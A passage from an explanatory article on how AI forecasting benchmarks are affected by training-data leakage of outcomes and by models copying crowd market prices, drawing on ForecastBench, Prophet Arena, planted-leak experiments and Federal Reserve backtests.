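The leakage-adjusted score is the measured Brier score plus the estimated leak, here 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. The clean model doesn't have to forecast as well as the tested one, because the calculation uses only changes in score. But its score has to change by as much as the tested model's would without leakage. If the clean model is too weak to benefit from fresher knowledge, its score will change too little and the estimate will include leakage that isn't there. If its performance falls faster than the tested model's would without leakage,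 the estimate will be too low and can hide a real leak.

Nobody can fully check this assumption, because the tested model's leak-free forecasts for the period before the cutoff are unknown. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the two models' trends on questions that resolved after both cutoffs, where neither model can have a leak. They also suggest trying several clean models and checking whether the estimates agree.

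To turn a jump at the cutoff into an adjusted score for the whole backtest, a researcher would also have to guess how error without leakage would have changed further back in time. Zhang and Stadie tried this with dated programming problems by fitting curves to scores from after the cutoff and extending them backwards. The implied correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to 0.172 depending on the curve and period, so they reported only the jump.

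### Asking the same question in different words

Zhang and Stadie also propose a probe that can detect a partial leak but can't measure its effect on the score. The researcher asks each question in several wordings, averages the answers, and checks whether the average forecast f is related to the remaining error, o − f.

If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and the forecast is uncorrelated with its error (the outcome minus the forecast). A partial leak makes the two correlated. Suppose the leak-free forecast is always 50% and a leak moves it halfway to the truth. The model then gives 75% when the event happens and 25% when it doesn't, so its high forecasts are always too low and its low forecasts too high. If the crowd price c is a good stand-in for the leak-free forecast, and the leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth,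 the covariance between forecast and error is w(1 − w) times the average of c(1 − c).

This is zero when w is 0 and also when w is 1, so the probe can't distinguish a perfect memory from no memory. Overconfidence, which is common in language models, has the opposite effect on the covariance and can hide a leak, so the researcher first has to correct the forecasts using questions known to be clean. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on Qwen3.5, one correction method gave a significant sign of leakage and another did not. They had decided in advance to require both methods to agree, so they did not count the result as a detection.

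### Tests with planted leaks

To test whether the methods work, Zhang and Stadie created a leak of known size. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens of text, mostly from Wikipedia, and mixed in news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's covered the same subjects but left the outcomes out.

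They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of the documents. The two models' Brier scores differed by −0.003 on questions with no copies, which was not significant. One copy improved the score of the model with the answers by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04 and 64 copies by 0.063. These effects may be larger than they would be on an ordinary set of questions, because the team had left out questions that the original model already answered confidently and correctly.

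The gains were largest on the hardest questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 copies, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved and used it to predict the gain in each fifth. The prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval for four of the five groups with 16 copies and three of the five with 64. It was much too high for the hardest questions, where the leak moved forecasts a smaller share of the way to the truth. Applying one value of w to every question would therefore overstate the leak's effect.

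The search for a jump found the planted leak at the right date. The jump was 0.052 for the model that received the answers and 0.012 for its twin. At a date 120 days earlier, when nothing should have changed, it was −0.014. But the true average gain on the 988 questions was 0.024, less than half the estimated jump.

Part of the excess came from a side effect of the training. In the planted documents, 83% of the outcomes were no, so the model became more likely to answer no to any question. This did little harm to its scores on the earlier questions, which mostly resolved no, but it raised (worsened) its Brier score by 0.028 on the later ones, 35.5% of which resolved yes. The method treated this worsening after the cutoff as an improvement before it.

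Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump as the total effect of the leaked text around the cutoff, and usually as an upper limit on the gain per question. Late coverage and nearly settled events can make a jump too small to be an upper limit. The experiment used a short extra round of training on many similar planted documents, which may have exaggerated the side effect.

The wording probe detected the planted leak only after Zhang and Stadie corrected the forecasts for overconfidence and subtracted the twin's result. Without those steps, it gave a negative value for both models.

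They also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch on data containing known numbers of copies of test questions. Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies raised it by about 40. The tests covered ordinary knowledge and reasoning, so the results confirm that repeated exposure raises scores but don't show that the methods can separate leakage from recency.

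### Results for leading models

Zhang and Stadie next applied the methods to leading models, using up to 1,646 ForecastBench market questions. For four models, they looked for a jump at each model's own cutoff and subtracted the change in two newer models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. For another group of five, they compared scores before and after July 2025 and subtracted the change in GPT-5, whose cutoff came before all of those questions resolved.

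The last column of the table gives the smallest leak that each test would have had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Model | Comparison | Estimated leakage | 95% interval | Smallest leak usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Own cutoff | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Own cutoff | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Own cutoff | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
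| GPT-5.5 | Own cutoff | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 | July 2025 | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | July 2025 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July 2025 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | July 2025 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | July 2025 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of these tests found significant leakage. The usual check would have flagged MiniMax-M3, which did 0.039 better on the older questions, but GPT-5 also did better on them by about the same amount. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly negative, probably because GPT-5's performance changed more than theirs for reasons unrelated to leakage. To show the effect of a badly chosen clean model, Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055,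 though its interval still included zero.

Zhang and Stadie did find a jump for GPT-5.5 with a more sensitive comparison. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that earlier models made before the questions resolved, so those forecasts can't contain a leak. They compared GPT-5.5's backtest with the stored forecasts of two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. At GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, its advantage over them fell by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) when they used questions within 90 days of the cutoff, and by 0.061 (0.024 to 0.093) when they used questions within 120 days.

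This is fairly good evidence of leakage, though the 90-day estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The same calculation at April 1, 2026, which is not a cutoff for GPT-5.5, gave a significant jump of 0.030, so the method can produce false positives. The largest jump at any date without a cutoff was 0.048, which is smaller than the jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff. A gradually changing difference between the models is also unlikely to explain the result, because it would have had to change by at least 0.024 per month, and the measured trend was close to zero.

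GPT-5.5's weaker result in the table is consistent with this. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 have January 2026 cutoffs, so they may have learned many of the same outcomes. Subtracting their scores would then remove part of the gain GPT-5.5 got from leakage.

Zhang and Stadie also used the method to find leakage in two older models on programming problems, where earlier work had documented it. GPT-4o solved 9.0 percentage points more problems from before its cutoff than the comparison predicted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 9.5 points more. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other dates tested. Claude's result fell just short of significance after they accounted for the problems' difficulty.

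### What a null result does not rule out

Zhang and Stadie describe five models as cleared of leakage at the level their tests could detect, but that level is high. They say that the July 2025 comparisons rule out a difference above 0.05 between the two periods, but Qwen3.5's interval extends to 0.074. Kimi K2.6's interval ends at 0.010, which is a much stronger result if GPT-5 was a suitable comparison.

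These comparisons can also miss leakage that affects both periods equally. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have learned outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If knowing those outcomes improved its scores by 0.04 in each period, the change between periods would be zero, and so would the estimated leak. The same applies in part to MiniMax-M3, whose cutoff is January 2026.

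A difference in score trends unrelated to leakage could also hide a leak. Over the periods in these comparisons, a difference of 0.005 per month in the direction opposite to the leak's effect would hide a leak of about 0.05. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3, there were too few questions to rule out a trend of that size.

Most of these tests could miss a leak large enough to change which forecaster scores better. The human crowd beat Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system by 0.030, and eight of the nine tests in the table had less than an 80% chance of detecting even a larger leak of 0.046.

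## How crowd prices reach the forecaster and change its score

Even when no later news has leaked, comparing an AI forecaster with a human crowd can mislead if the forecaster knew the crowd price.

### Three ways to learn the price

Some benchmarks include the crowd price in the prompt with the question. A developer can also supply it through a tool. Murphy let a forecaster request the last 60 days of prices for Polymarket and Manifold questions, cut off at the as-of date. This history was meant to help the model decide how much to rely on the market. The tool seemed no more useful than web search alone, perhaps because the model could not interpret the prices.

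A forecaster that searches for news about a question may also find the market's page. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger warn that as models become more capable, they could start looking up prices without being told to. They work on ForecastBench, which is meant to keep prices from some of the models it tests.

Training text can contain prices too. If the central-bank question opened on January 10 and a model's training text ended two weeks later, that text could include an article quoting the odds. The model would probably remember them only vaguely, because prices change from day to day. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested whether models remembered the outcomes, but not the prices, of 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi. Recall was poor on subjects such as the weather, where questions often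 concerned a single day. But even a rough memory that one candidate was the clear favourite would pull a forecast towards the crowd's.

### Why matching the crowd can prove little

In the central-bank example, the crowd price was 0.30 and the bank did not cut. Suppose a model would have answered 0.70 without seeing the price, for a Brier score of 0.49. If it sees the price and moves nine tenths of the way towards it, it answers 0.34 and scores 0.1156, close to the crowd's 0.09. A poor forecaster that did this on every question would look almost as good as the crowd. The claim that it "matches the human crowd" would be circular, because most of its answer came from the crowd.

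A live test has the same problem, and it can also reward copying in a second way if researchers use crowd prices to score questions that are still open. In the original version of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues gave each open market question a provisional score, the squared difference between the forecast and the previous day's crowd price. If a model copied a price of 0.30 and the price then rose to 0.35, the copied forecast would score 0.0025. An independent forecast of 0.60 would get a worse score, 0.0625, even if the event later happened. Karger and colleagues defended this method by arguing that crowd prices tend to approach the truth as resolution nears, and they replaced the provisional scores once the questions resolved.

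Alur and colleagues also scored forecasts against market prices in their live test of the AIA Forecaster. On 1,750 open markets, it scored 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without, which they took as evidence that search improves forecasting. They had withheld the prices and blocked the largest market websites, but if other pages quoted the odds, search would have brought the forecasts closer to the market without improving them. Forecasts on the 64 markets that had closed don't have this problem, because they were scored against outcomes. The market scored 0.1111 on these, slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster with search, but the sample was too small to show which was better.

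### ForecastBench with and without the price

ForecastBench releases a new set of 500 questions every two weeks, and half of them come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Its organisers create each set ten days before forecasts are due and record the crowd price of every market question on that day. ForecastBench calls this shown price the freeze value. Karger and colleagues chose the ten-day gap to leave time for a survey of human forecasters. They gave AI teams the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so the price was nine days old when the teams received it.

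The other half of the questions come from datasets and concern things like share prices and chess ratings. They also have freeze values, but these are current figures from the data, such as a player's rating, not forecasts.

ForecastBench's staff run models on the same questions with and without the crowd price. The Baseline leaderboard uses the runs without the price, in which models also have no search or other tools. On the Tournament leaderboard, models get the price and can use any tools, and outside teams can enter.

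The original paper, published in 2025, tested models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate. The table shows its Brier scores (lower is better) with and without freeze values, using the same instructions in both cases.

| Questions | Without freeze values | With freeze values |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.133 | 0.107 |
| Dataset | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Overall | 0.136 | 0.122 |

The whole improvement came from the market questions. Alur and colleagues later calculated that the price alone scored 0.096 on these questions, so Claude would have done better by copying it. When Karger and colleagues gave Claude news articles as well as the price, its market score worsened slightly to 0.112.

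A much larger comparison followed in August 2026, when *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used ForecastBench's public records to recalculate the effect of showing the price. It covers 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs, each pair answering the same question with and without the price. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the data and scoring code are open, so anyone can check the results.

The price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points on the Brier Index (higher is better). The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. (The median gain need not equal the difference between these medians.) Without the price, the models did little better than always answering 50%. Models given the price still scored below the 70.93 they would have got by copying it.

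This gain is far larger than the one in the original paper, where Claude's improvement from 0.133 to 0.107 is a rise of less than four points on the same index, from 63.5 to 67.3. One likely reason is that Claude was the best model without the price, while Dominus reports the median run. Another is that the original paper scored open questions against the crowd price, which penalizes uninformed guesses less. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 against either outcome, but only 0.04 against a crowd price of 0.30.

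Dominus's result applies to ForecastBench's own runs, in which models can't search. Alur and colleagues tested whether the price also helps a forecaster that can. They ran a backtest on ForecastBench's market questions under four conditions, with these Brier scores:

| | Price withheld | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price helped in both cases. Alur and colleagues conclude that having the price makes search much less important, because the price already sums up a lot of news. Their figures only weakly support this, since search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. The forecaster apparently found useful information that the price did not reflect, although in a backtest some of it could have been later news.

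A forecaster that can search may also find a newer price than the one in its prompt. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the price in the prompt had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the day forecasts were due. To keep teams from gaining an advantage by collecting prices from market websites, Karger and colleagues filled in the due-date crowd price when a model gave no answer to a market question. ForecastBench now fills in 50%, so an outside team has more reason to look up the latest price.

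### Market data in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues' live benchmark, takes its questions from Kalshi and gives every model fresh prices. Just before each forecast, software collects the last traded price and the current asking prices for yes and no. The prompt combines these with summaries of web pages that another model, GPT-4o, found by searching. It also includes a note that market data can show what traders think and an instruction not to rely on this data alone.

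Yang and colleagues compared models' forecasts with market prices on markets that resolved yes. Most models' forecasts were close to the price but usually less confident. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the price fairly closely, while Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a very high probability even when traders were almost certain. Yang and colleagues interpret this as caution. But because they looked only at markets that resolved yes, a general tendency to give low probabilities would have produced the same pattern.

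On 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. Yang and colleagues write that a model that outperforms the market shows a real advantage over the human consensus. This difference is too small to establish such an advantage, and a model that saw the price and changed it only a little would also be expected to score close to the market.

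They also tested how much the models depended on prices, using 100 events and four kinds of prompt. On average, models did worst with neither news nor prices and best with both. With prices alone, they did only slightly worse than with both, though forecast quality varied more. For these events, the price apparently contained most of the information in the prompt that the models could use.

### What gets past a block on market websites

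Researchers who want an independent forecast can leave the price out of the prompt and block market websites in search. Alur and colleagues did this for the largest prediction markets. But the same information still appears on other pages. A news article may mention that traders put the chance of a rate cut at 30%, and bookmakers publish odds on elections and sports.

Interest-rate trackers can also leak market prices to a forecaster. The best known, CME FedWatch, uses the prices of financial contracts to calculate the probability of each possible decision by the US Federal Reserve. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times backtest in which an AI forecaster did about as well as the market on these decisions. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the AI reported that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". For the September 2025 meeting, it named FedWatch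 and Polymarket as starting points, so blocking only Polymarket would have left FedWatch available. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the AI's explanations support its point.

A developer could also have another model delete every probability from the search results, but it would still be hard to decide what else to remove. An article that calls a rate cut "widely expected" gives much of the same information as the price, and bond yields also reflect what traders think the central bank will do. If the developer removed all of this, the forecaster would have less information than an ordinary newspaper reader. Blocking market websites therefore reduces the crowd's influence but does not guarantee an independent forecast.

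### The case for showing prices

A test that hides the crowd price may underestimate a system's accuracy in practice, because users who want the best forecast would give the system that price.

The superforecasters on ForecastBench saw crowd prices too. Dominus found that all 90 market questions in the human survey showed the price, and that some superforecasters used it in their explanations. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the AI teams' task an "open-book exercise" and criticises some systems for "copying the answer key", but hiding prices only from the AI systems would have favoured the humans in the comparison.

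However, most questions have no crowd price. Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A company that wants to know whether its own project will finish on time usually can't look up a market price. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide differences in ability that would matter in such cases. Two systems that score about the same with access to the price may score very differently without it.

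Which condition to use depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| What the forecaster gets | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| The price in its prompt | How accurate is the system when a market exists and the user supplies its price? |
| No price in the prompt, but unrestricted search | How accurate is the whole system, including any prices it finds for itself? |
| No price in the prompt, and search with market websites blocked | How well does it forecast from news and other sources, some of which may quote odds? |
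| No price and no search | How well does the model forecast from the question and what it learned in training? |

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that an AI system had for the first time ranked above superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. Both had access to crowd prices, so the result does not show which would forecast better on a question that no market covers.

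## Does the forecaster add anything to the price?

A forecaster that only matches the market's Brier score may still be useful, because if its probabilities differ from the market's, combining the two gives better forecasts than either alone.

### Three tests of added information

All three tests compare the forecast f with the crowd price c and the outcome o. The price has to come from the same moment as the forecast. Otherwise, the later of the two gets credit for news that came out in between.

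The simplest test is the average difference between the two Brier scores:

Brier difference = average of (c − o)² − (f − o)²

A positive result means that the forecaster was more accurate than the price. This helps someone who has to choose between the two, but it can miss useful information. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.75, the price is 0.70 and the forecast is 0.80. The expected Brier score of any answer r is

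0.75 × 0.25 + (r − 0.75)² = 0.1875 + (r − 0.75)²

The expected score is 0.19 for both the price and the forecast, so the expected difference is zero. Their average, 0.75, equals the true probability and has a lower expected score of 0.1875.

A researcher can detect this by testing a blend of the two:

blend = (1 − w)c + wf

The researcher finds the weight w, between 0 and 1, that gives the blend the lowest Brier score on some questions, then checks whether that blend beats the price on other questions. If the forecaster copied the price, every blend equals the price and can't beat it. With equal weights, the blend's Brier score is the average of the two separate scores minus a quarter of the average of (f − c)². Two equally accurate sources therefore gain more from averaging when they disagree more.

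A forecaster can be less accurate than the price and still improve it. Let B₁ be the price's average Brier score, B₂ the forecaster's, and D the average of (f − c)². The best weight on the forecaster is

w = 1/2 + (B₁ − B₂)/(2D)

and the blend then scores B₁ − w²D. If the price scores 0.10, the forecaster scores 0.12 and D is 0.04, the best weight is 0.25 and the blend scores 0.0975. The forecaster stops being useful in a blend only when its score is worse than the price's by D or more.

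The remaining test is a regression, which estimates how outcomes depend on the price and the forecast together. If L(p) means log(p/(1 − p)), a common form is

L(probability of yes) = a + b·L(c) + d·L(f)

If the price already contains everything useful in the forecast, d is zero.

The regression can separate new information from a simple correction to the price. Suppose a platform's prices are usually too close to 50%. A program that moved every price away from 50% by a fixed formula could beat the price, and improve a blend, without any information beyond the price. The regression can make the same correction from the price alone with b above 1, so the program's output would add nothing to the regression.

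This test works badly when forecasts stay close to the price. The data then can't separate the forecast's predictive value from the price's, and the estimates of b and d vary widely from one set of questions to another.

### Forecasts that closely match the price

Bastani and colleagues found that several models on ForecastBench copied the crowd price when it was in the prompt. One was GPT-4.5, the most accurate model on market questions at the time. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues point out that looking up the current price would have worked better.

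The exact matches are strong evidence that GPT-4.5 was copying. A high correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because forecasters who read the same news often reach similar answers, especially on questions that are nearly settled. If traders put the chance of an event at 1%, a model that has never seen the price may well answer 1% too.

Dominus looked for other ForecastBench entries that closely matched the market price. Of 531 sets of forecasts with at least 50 resolved market questions, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, and nine of those were above 0.99. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so it is unclear whether these systems used the price in the question set, looked up a newer one, or reached similar answers independently.

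A researcher could test how much a model relies on the price by showing it an altered one. If changing the price from 0.30 to 0.45 moved the forecast by almost as much, the model would be following the price. Following it can be reasonable, since a forecaster who knows no more than the traders should submit their price. But forecasts that stay within half a percentage point of the price can add very little to it, whether or not the model copied it.

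### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Entries on ForecastBench answer different questions, because new models join after the older questions have resolved. A plain Brier score would favour forecasters who happened to get easier questions. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench therefore subtracts the squared error of the crowd price m on the day forecasts were due:

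Adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)²

The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's. This is the Brier difference with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster answers 0.40 and the question resolves yes, for a Brier score of 0.36. If the price was 0.30, the market's Brier score is 0.49 and the adjusted score is −0.13. If the price was 0.90, the market's Brier score is 0.01 and the adjusted score is 0.35.

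Dominus reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested this method in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true ability. Rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

To turn the adjusted score into a Brier Index, ForecastBench adds back C, the market's average Brier score over all the resolved market questions:

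Brier Index = (1 − √(average adjusted score + C)) × 100

On August 11, 2026, C was 0.0769. Submitting the due-date price on every question gives an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. Submitting the older price in the prompt scores 0.0076 worse, so the price-copying baseline is an index of 70.93.

| Forecaster | Average adjusted score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi, the highest-ranked AI system in the comparison | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
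| Superforecasters (median forecast) | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date | 0 | 72.26 |
| Price shown in the prompt | 0.0076 | 70.93 |

C changes as more questions resolve, which changes the baseline. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and their adjusted score stayed the same between April and August 2026. But their published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, because the market's average error over the whole pool of questions had risen by 37%. A Brier Index from one date therefore can't be compared with a baseline from another.

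### Which entries beat the price

Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries did better or worse than the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

The correction is necessary because some entries will beat the market by luck. Dominus estimated that 90 of the entries could plausibly be as accurate as the market. If all 90 were exactly as accurate, about two would still appear significantly better in an ordinary test. Two entries did appear better, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus's correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. For both entries to pass it, their p-values would have needed to be below about 0.0002.

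Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for the superforecasters and Cassi are still worth reading, because other people had singled out both weeks earlier. The argument is good for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench's organisers chose as a human standard before they made any forecasts. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had named it in July for its high score on the same leaderboard, and much of that score came from the same outcomes.

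Dominus describes the 442 figure as the number of entries that did worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the newer due-date price, which is harder to beat. The 527 entries also outnumber the 273 on the Tournament leaderboard, so some may be runs in which the model never saw a price. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored no higher than the price-copying baseline. This simpler count ignores uncertainty, but it compares entries with the price they were shown.

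Beating the market is hard partly because many questions are nearly settled. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If the price is 0.03 and the true chance is 0.01, a perfect forecast improves on the price's expected Brier score by only 0.0004. If the price is correct and a forecaster answers 0.20, the forecaster's expected score is worse than the price's by 0.0289, so a few careless answers can cancel many small improvements.

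The mix of questions can also affect the adjusted score. Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, with an adjusted score 0.035 better than on nearly settled questions. That difference is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, but among the 90 stronger entries it was only 0.013. Giving the superforecasters the same mix of questions as everyone else would have changed their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

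### The AIA Forecaster and the market

The best evidence that an AI forecaster can add to the price comes from Alur and colleagues' tests of the AIA Forecaster. In their backtest on 76 ForecastBench market questions, the system scored 0.075 when it was given the price, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). Copying the price would have produced the same score, so the system's changes improved on the prices overall.

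Part of this lead may come from newer information. The price in the prompt was ten days old, while the AIA Forecaster could search for news up to the due date. On Dominus's larger set of questions, the market's score improved over those ten days by an amount equal to about a third of the AIA Forecaster's lead. The sample is also small. Superforecasters scored 0.074 on the same questions, and even their lead over the market was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

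Alur and colleagues also blended the AIA Forecaster's answers with the price. The best weights were 0.87 for the forecaster and 0.14 for the price (they don't add up to 1 because of rounding). To test the blend, they scored it on each question using weights chosen from all the other questions. It scored 0.079, slightly worse than the forecaster alone. They conclude that the price added nothing to the forecasts, but the forecasts had already taken the price into account.

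They then built a harder test from 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They left out markets with little trading and asked for a forecast at five dates in each market's life, which gave 1,610 questions. This time the market was ahead:

| Forecast | Brier score | Weight in the blend (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
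| Market price | 0.111 | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| Blend of both | 0.106 | |

The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the price, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), but the blend of the two was more accurate than either. The Brier difference alone would not reveal this. Under the formula for the best weight, these figures imply that the forecast and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points, so the system was not simply copying the price.

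The intervals may be too narrow, because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome. Leaked news is a more serious concern. A forecaster that finds the answer through search will disagree with the price in the right direction, which looks the same as adding information. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, search would need to have revealed the answers to at least 8% of the questions to produce the whole improvement of 0.005. Alur and colleagues' audit found leaks in only a small share of search results, but that doesn't rule out leaks on this many questions.

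The AIA Forecaster's lead of 0.011 over the market in the live test could easily be due to luck, though later news can't explain it. If the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 64 questions has a standard error of 0.019. Reliably detecting a lead of 0.011 would take about 1,500 questions.

### How much leading models add on ForecastBench

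Vaticinus Research (2026) used the regression approach in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, so it has an interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short. Its data are public and cover 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026.

Vaticinus first tried ranking models by the coefficient d. When it split the questions in each round into random halves, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. It therefore measured how much better the regression predicts outcomes when it includes the forecast as well as the price:

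Gain = (log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price only)/N

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the regression gives to what happened, and N is the number of questions. Adding even a useless variable to a regression improves its fit to the data used to estimate it. The expected improvement from a useless forecast is 1/(2N), or 0.01 with 50 questions, so Vaticinus subtracted this amount.

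The models' average gain was then 0.0012. If every price were 50%, a forecaster would gain about as much by correctly moving each one to 52.5% or 47.5%. The gain did not increase over the two years, although the models became much more capable.

Showing models the price did not reduce their gain. In 46 pairs of runs, the gain before correction was 0.0008 without the price and 0.0028 with it. The models had apparently contributed so little of their own that copying the price could replace almost nothing. Most of these models had no tools, and better search could change the result. Systems from outside teams, many of which can search, had a higher average gain of 0.0040, but it fell to almost zero when Vaticinus left out their best round.

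Human forecasters did much better on the one round for which their forecasts are public. On average, 23 superforecasters gained 0.091, roughly what someone would gain by correctly changing prices of 50% to 71% or 29%. Vaticinus concludes that the measure can detect added information.

The size of the human result is doubtful, however. Vaticinus gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions that the superforecasters answered, while Dominus gives it 0.1003 on 57 questions from the same round, using the price on the due date. Their scores for the superforecasters are much closer, at 0.087 and 0.083. Vaticinus may have used the older price from the question set, which would give the superforecasters credit for up to ten days of news that came out after that price was recorded. Models without search could not have used that news.

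### Manifold prices at each model's cutoff

Some studies use questions from prediction markets but never compare the forecasts with the prices. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions from after their training cutoffs, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while a forecast that always gave the overall frequency of yes scored about 0.216. The models' forecasts therefore contained some information about individual questions, but traders may already have had all of it.

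Douven compared 15 models with market prices on 208 Manifold questions. The models could not search, and traders setting the final price would have seen months of news that the models had not. Douven therefore compared each model with the last price from before the start of its cutoff month. The models' Brier scores were still 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, scored 0.273, while the market prices it was compared with scored 0.132.

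For questions with no trades before a model's cutoff, Douven used the starting price, which may date from after the cutoff and so give the market an unfair advantage. This affected about a quarter of the questions for the four models with the earliest cutoffs. Leaving out these questions changed the range only slightly, to between 1.40 and 2.68.

Matching the dates does not give traders and models exactly the same information. Traders follow a particular question closely, while a model's training text may contain little about the final weeks before its cutoff. On the other hand, some models may have learned the outcomes of older questions in training, which should have helped them, but they still lost to the market.

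This is clear evidence that these models were worse than the market when they answered briefly and without search. It is much weaker evidence about full forecasting systems, because every model scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Douven also did not test a blend with the price. By the earlier formula, blending in Claude's forecasts could still have improved on the price if the average squared gap between the two was more than 0.141, a typical gap of at least 38 percentage points.

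### Federal Reserve decisions

The Financial Times backtest on Federal Reserve decisions compared the AI, the market and superforecasters on decisions going back to November 2024. Tim Harford, a columnist at the newspaper, wrote in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that AI systems do not beat the market on such decisions, "although they're no worse." Good Judgment quotes the newspaper's conclusion that the system lacks "the judgment to see where the market errs and improve upon it."

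The AI had relied on trackers built from market prices, so it was likely to tie with the market even if it had no insight of its own. The newspaper's comparison doesn't show whether blending the AI's forecasts with the market price would have improved on the price alone.

The market could be beaten. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, an earlier Financial Times analysis found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on Federal Reserve decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment, which sells those superforecasters' predictions, gives the example of the September 2025 meeting, when the Federal Reserve cut rates. The superforecasters had put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% before it moved closer to the others.

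One such success is weak evidence of better judgment. If the market was at 92%, a forecast of 100% beat the market's Brier score by only 0.0064. Had there been no cut, the same forecast would have scored 0.1536 worse than the market, enough to cancel 24 such successes. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so a test from November 2024 to mid-2026 covers only about 14 decisions, and a single surprise could change which forecaster scores better.

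## What the published live benchmarks protect against

All live benchmarks keep out later news, but they differ in how easily a forecaster can copy a crowd, how far in the future their questions resolve, and how fairly they compare AI with people.

The table covers three benchmarks from earlier sections and two others. FutureX, which researchers at ByteDance and several universities launched in 2025, collects questions automatically from 195 websites. The other is *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), in which four AI systems forecast every match of the tournament.

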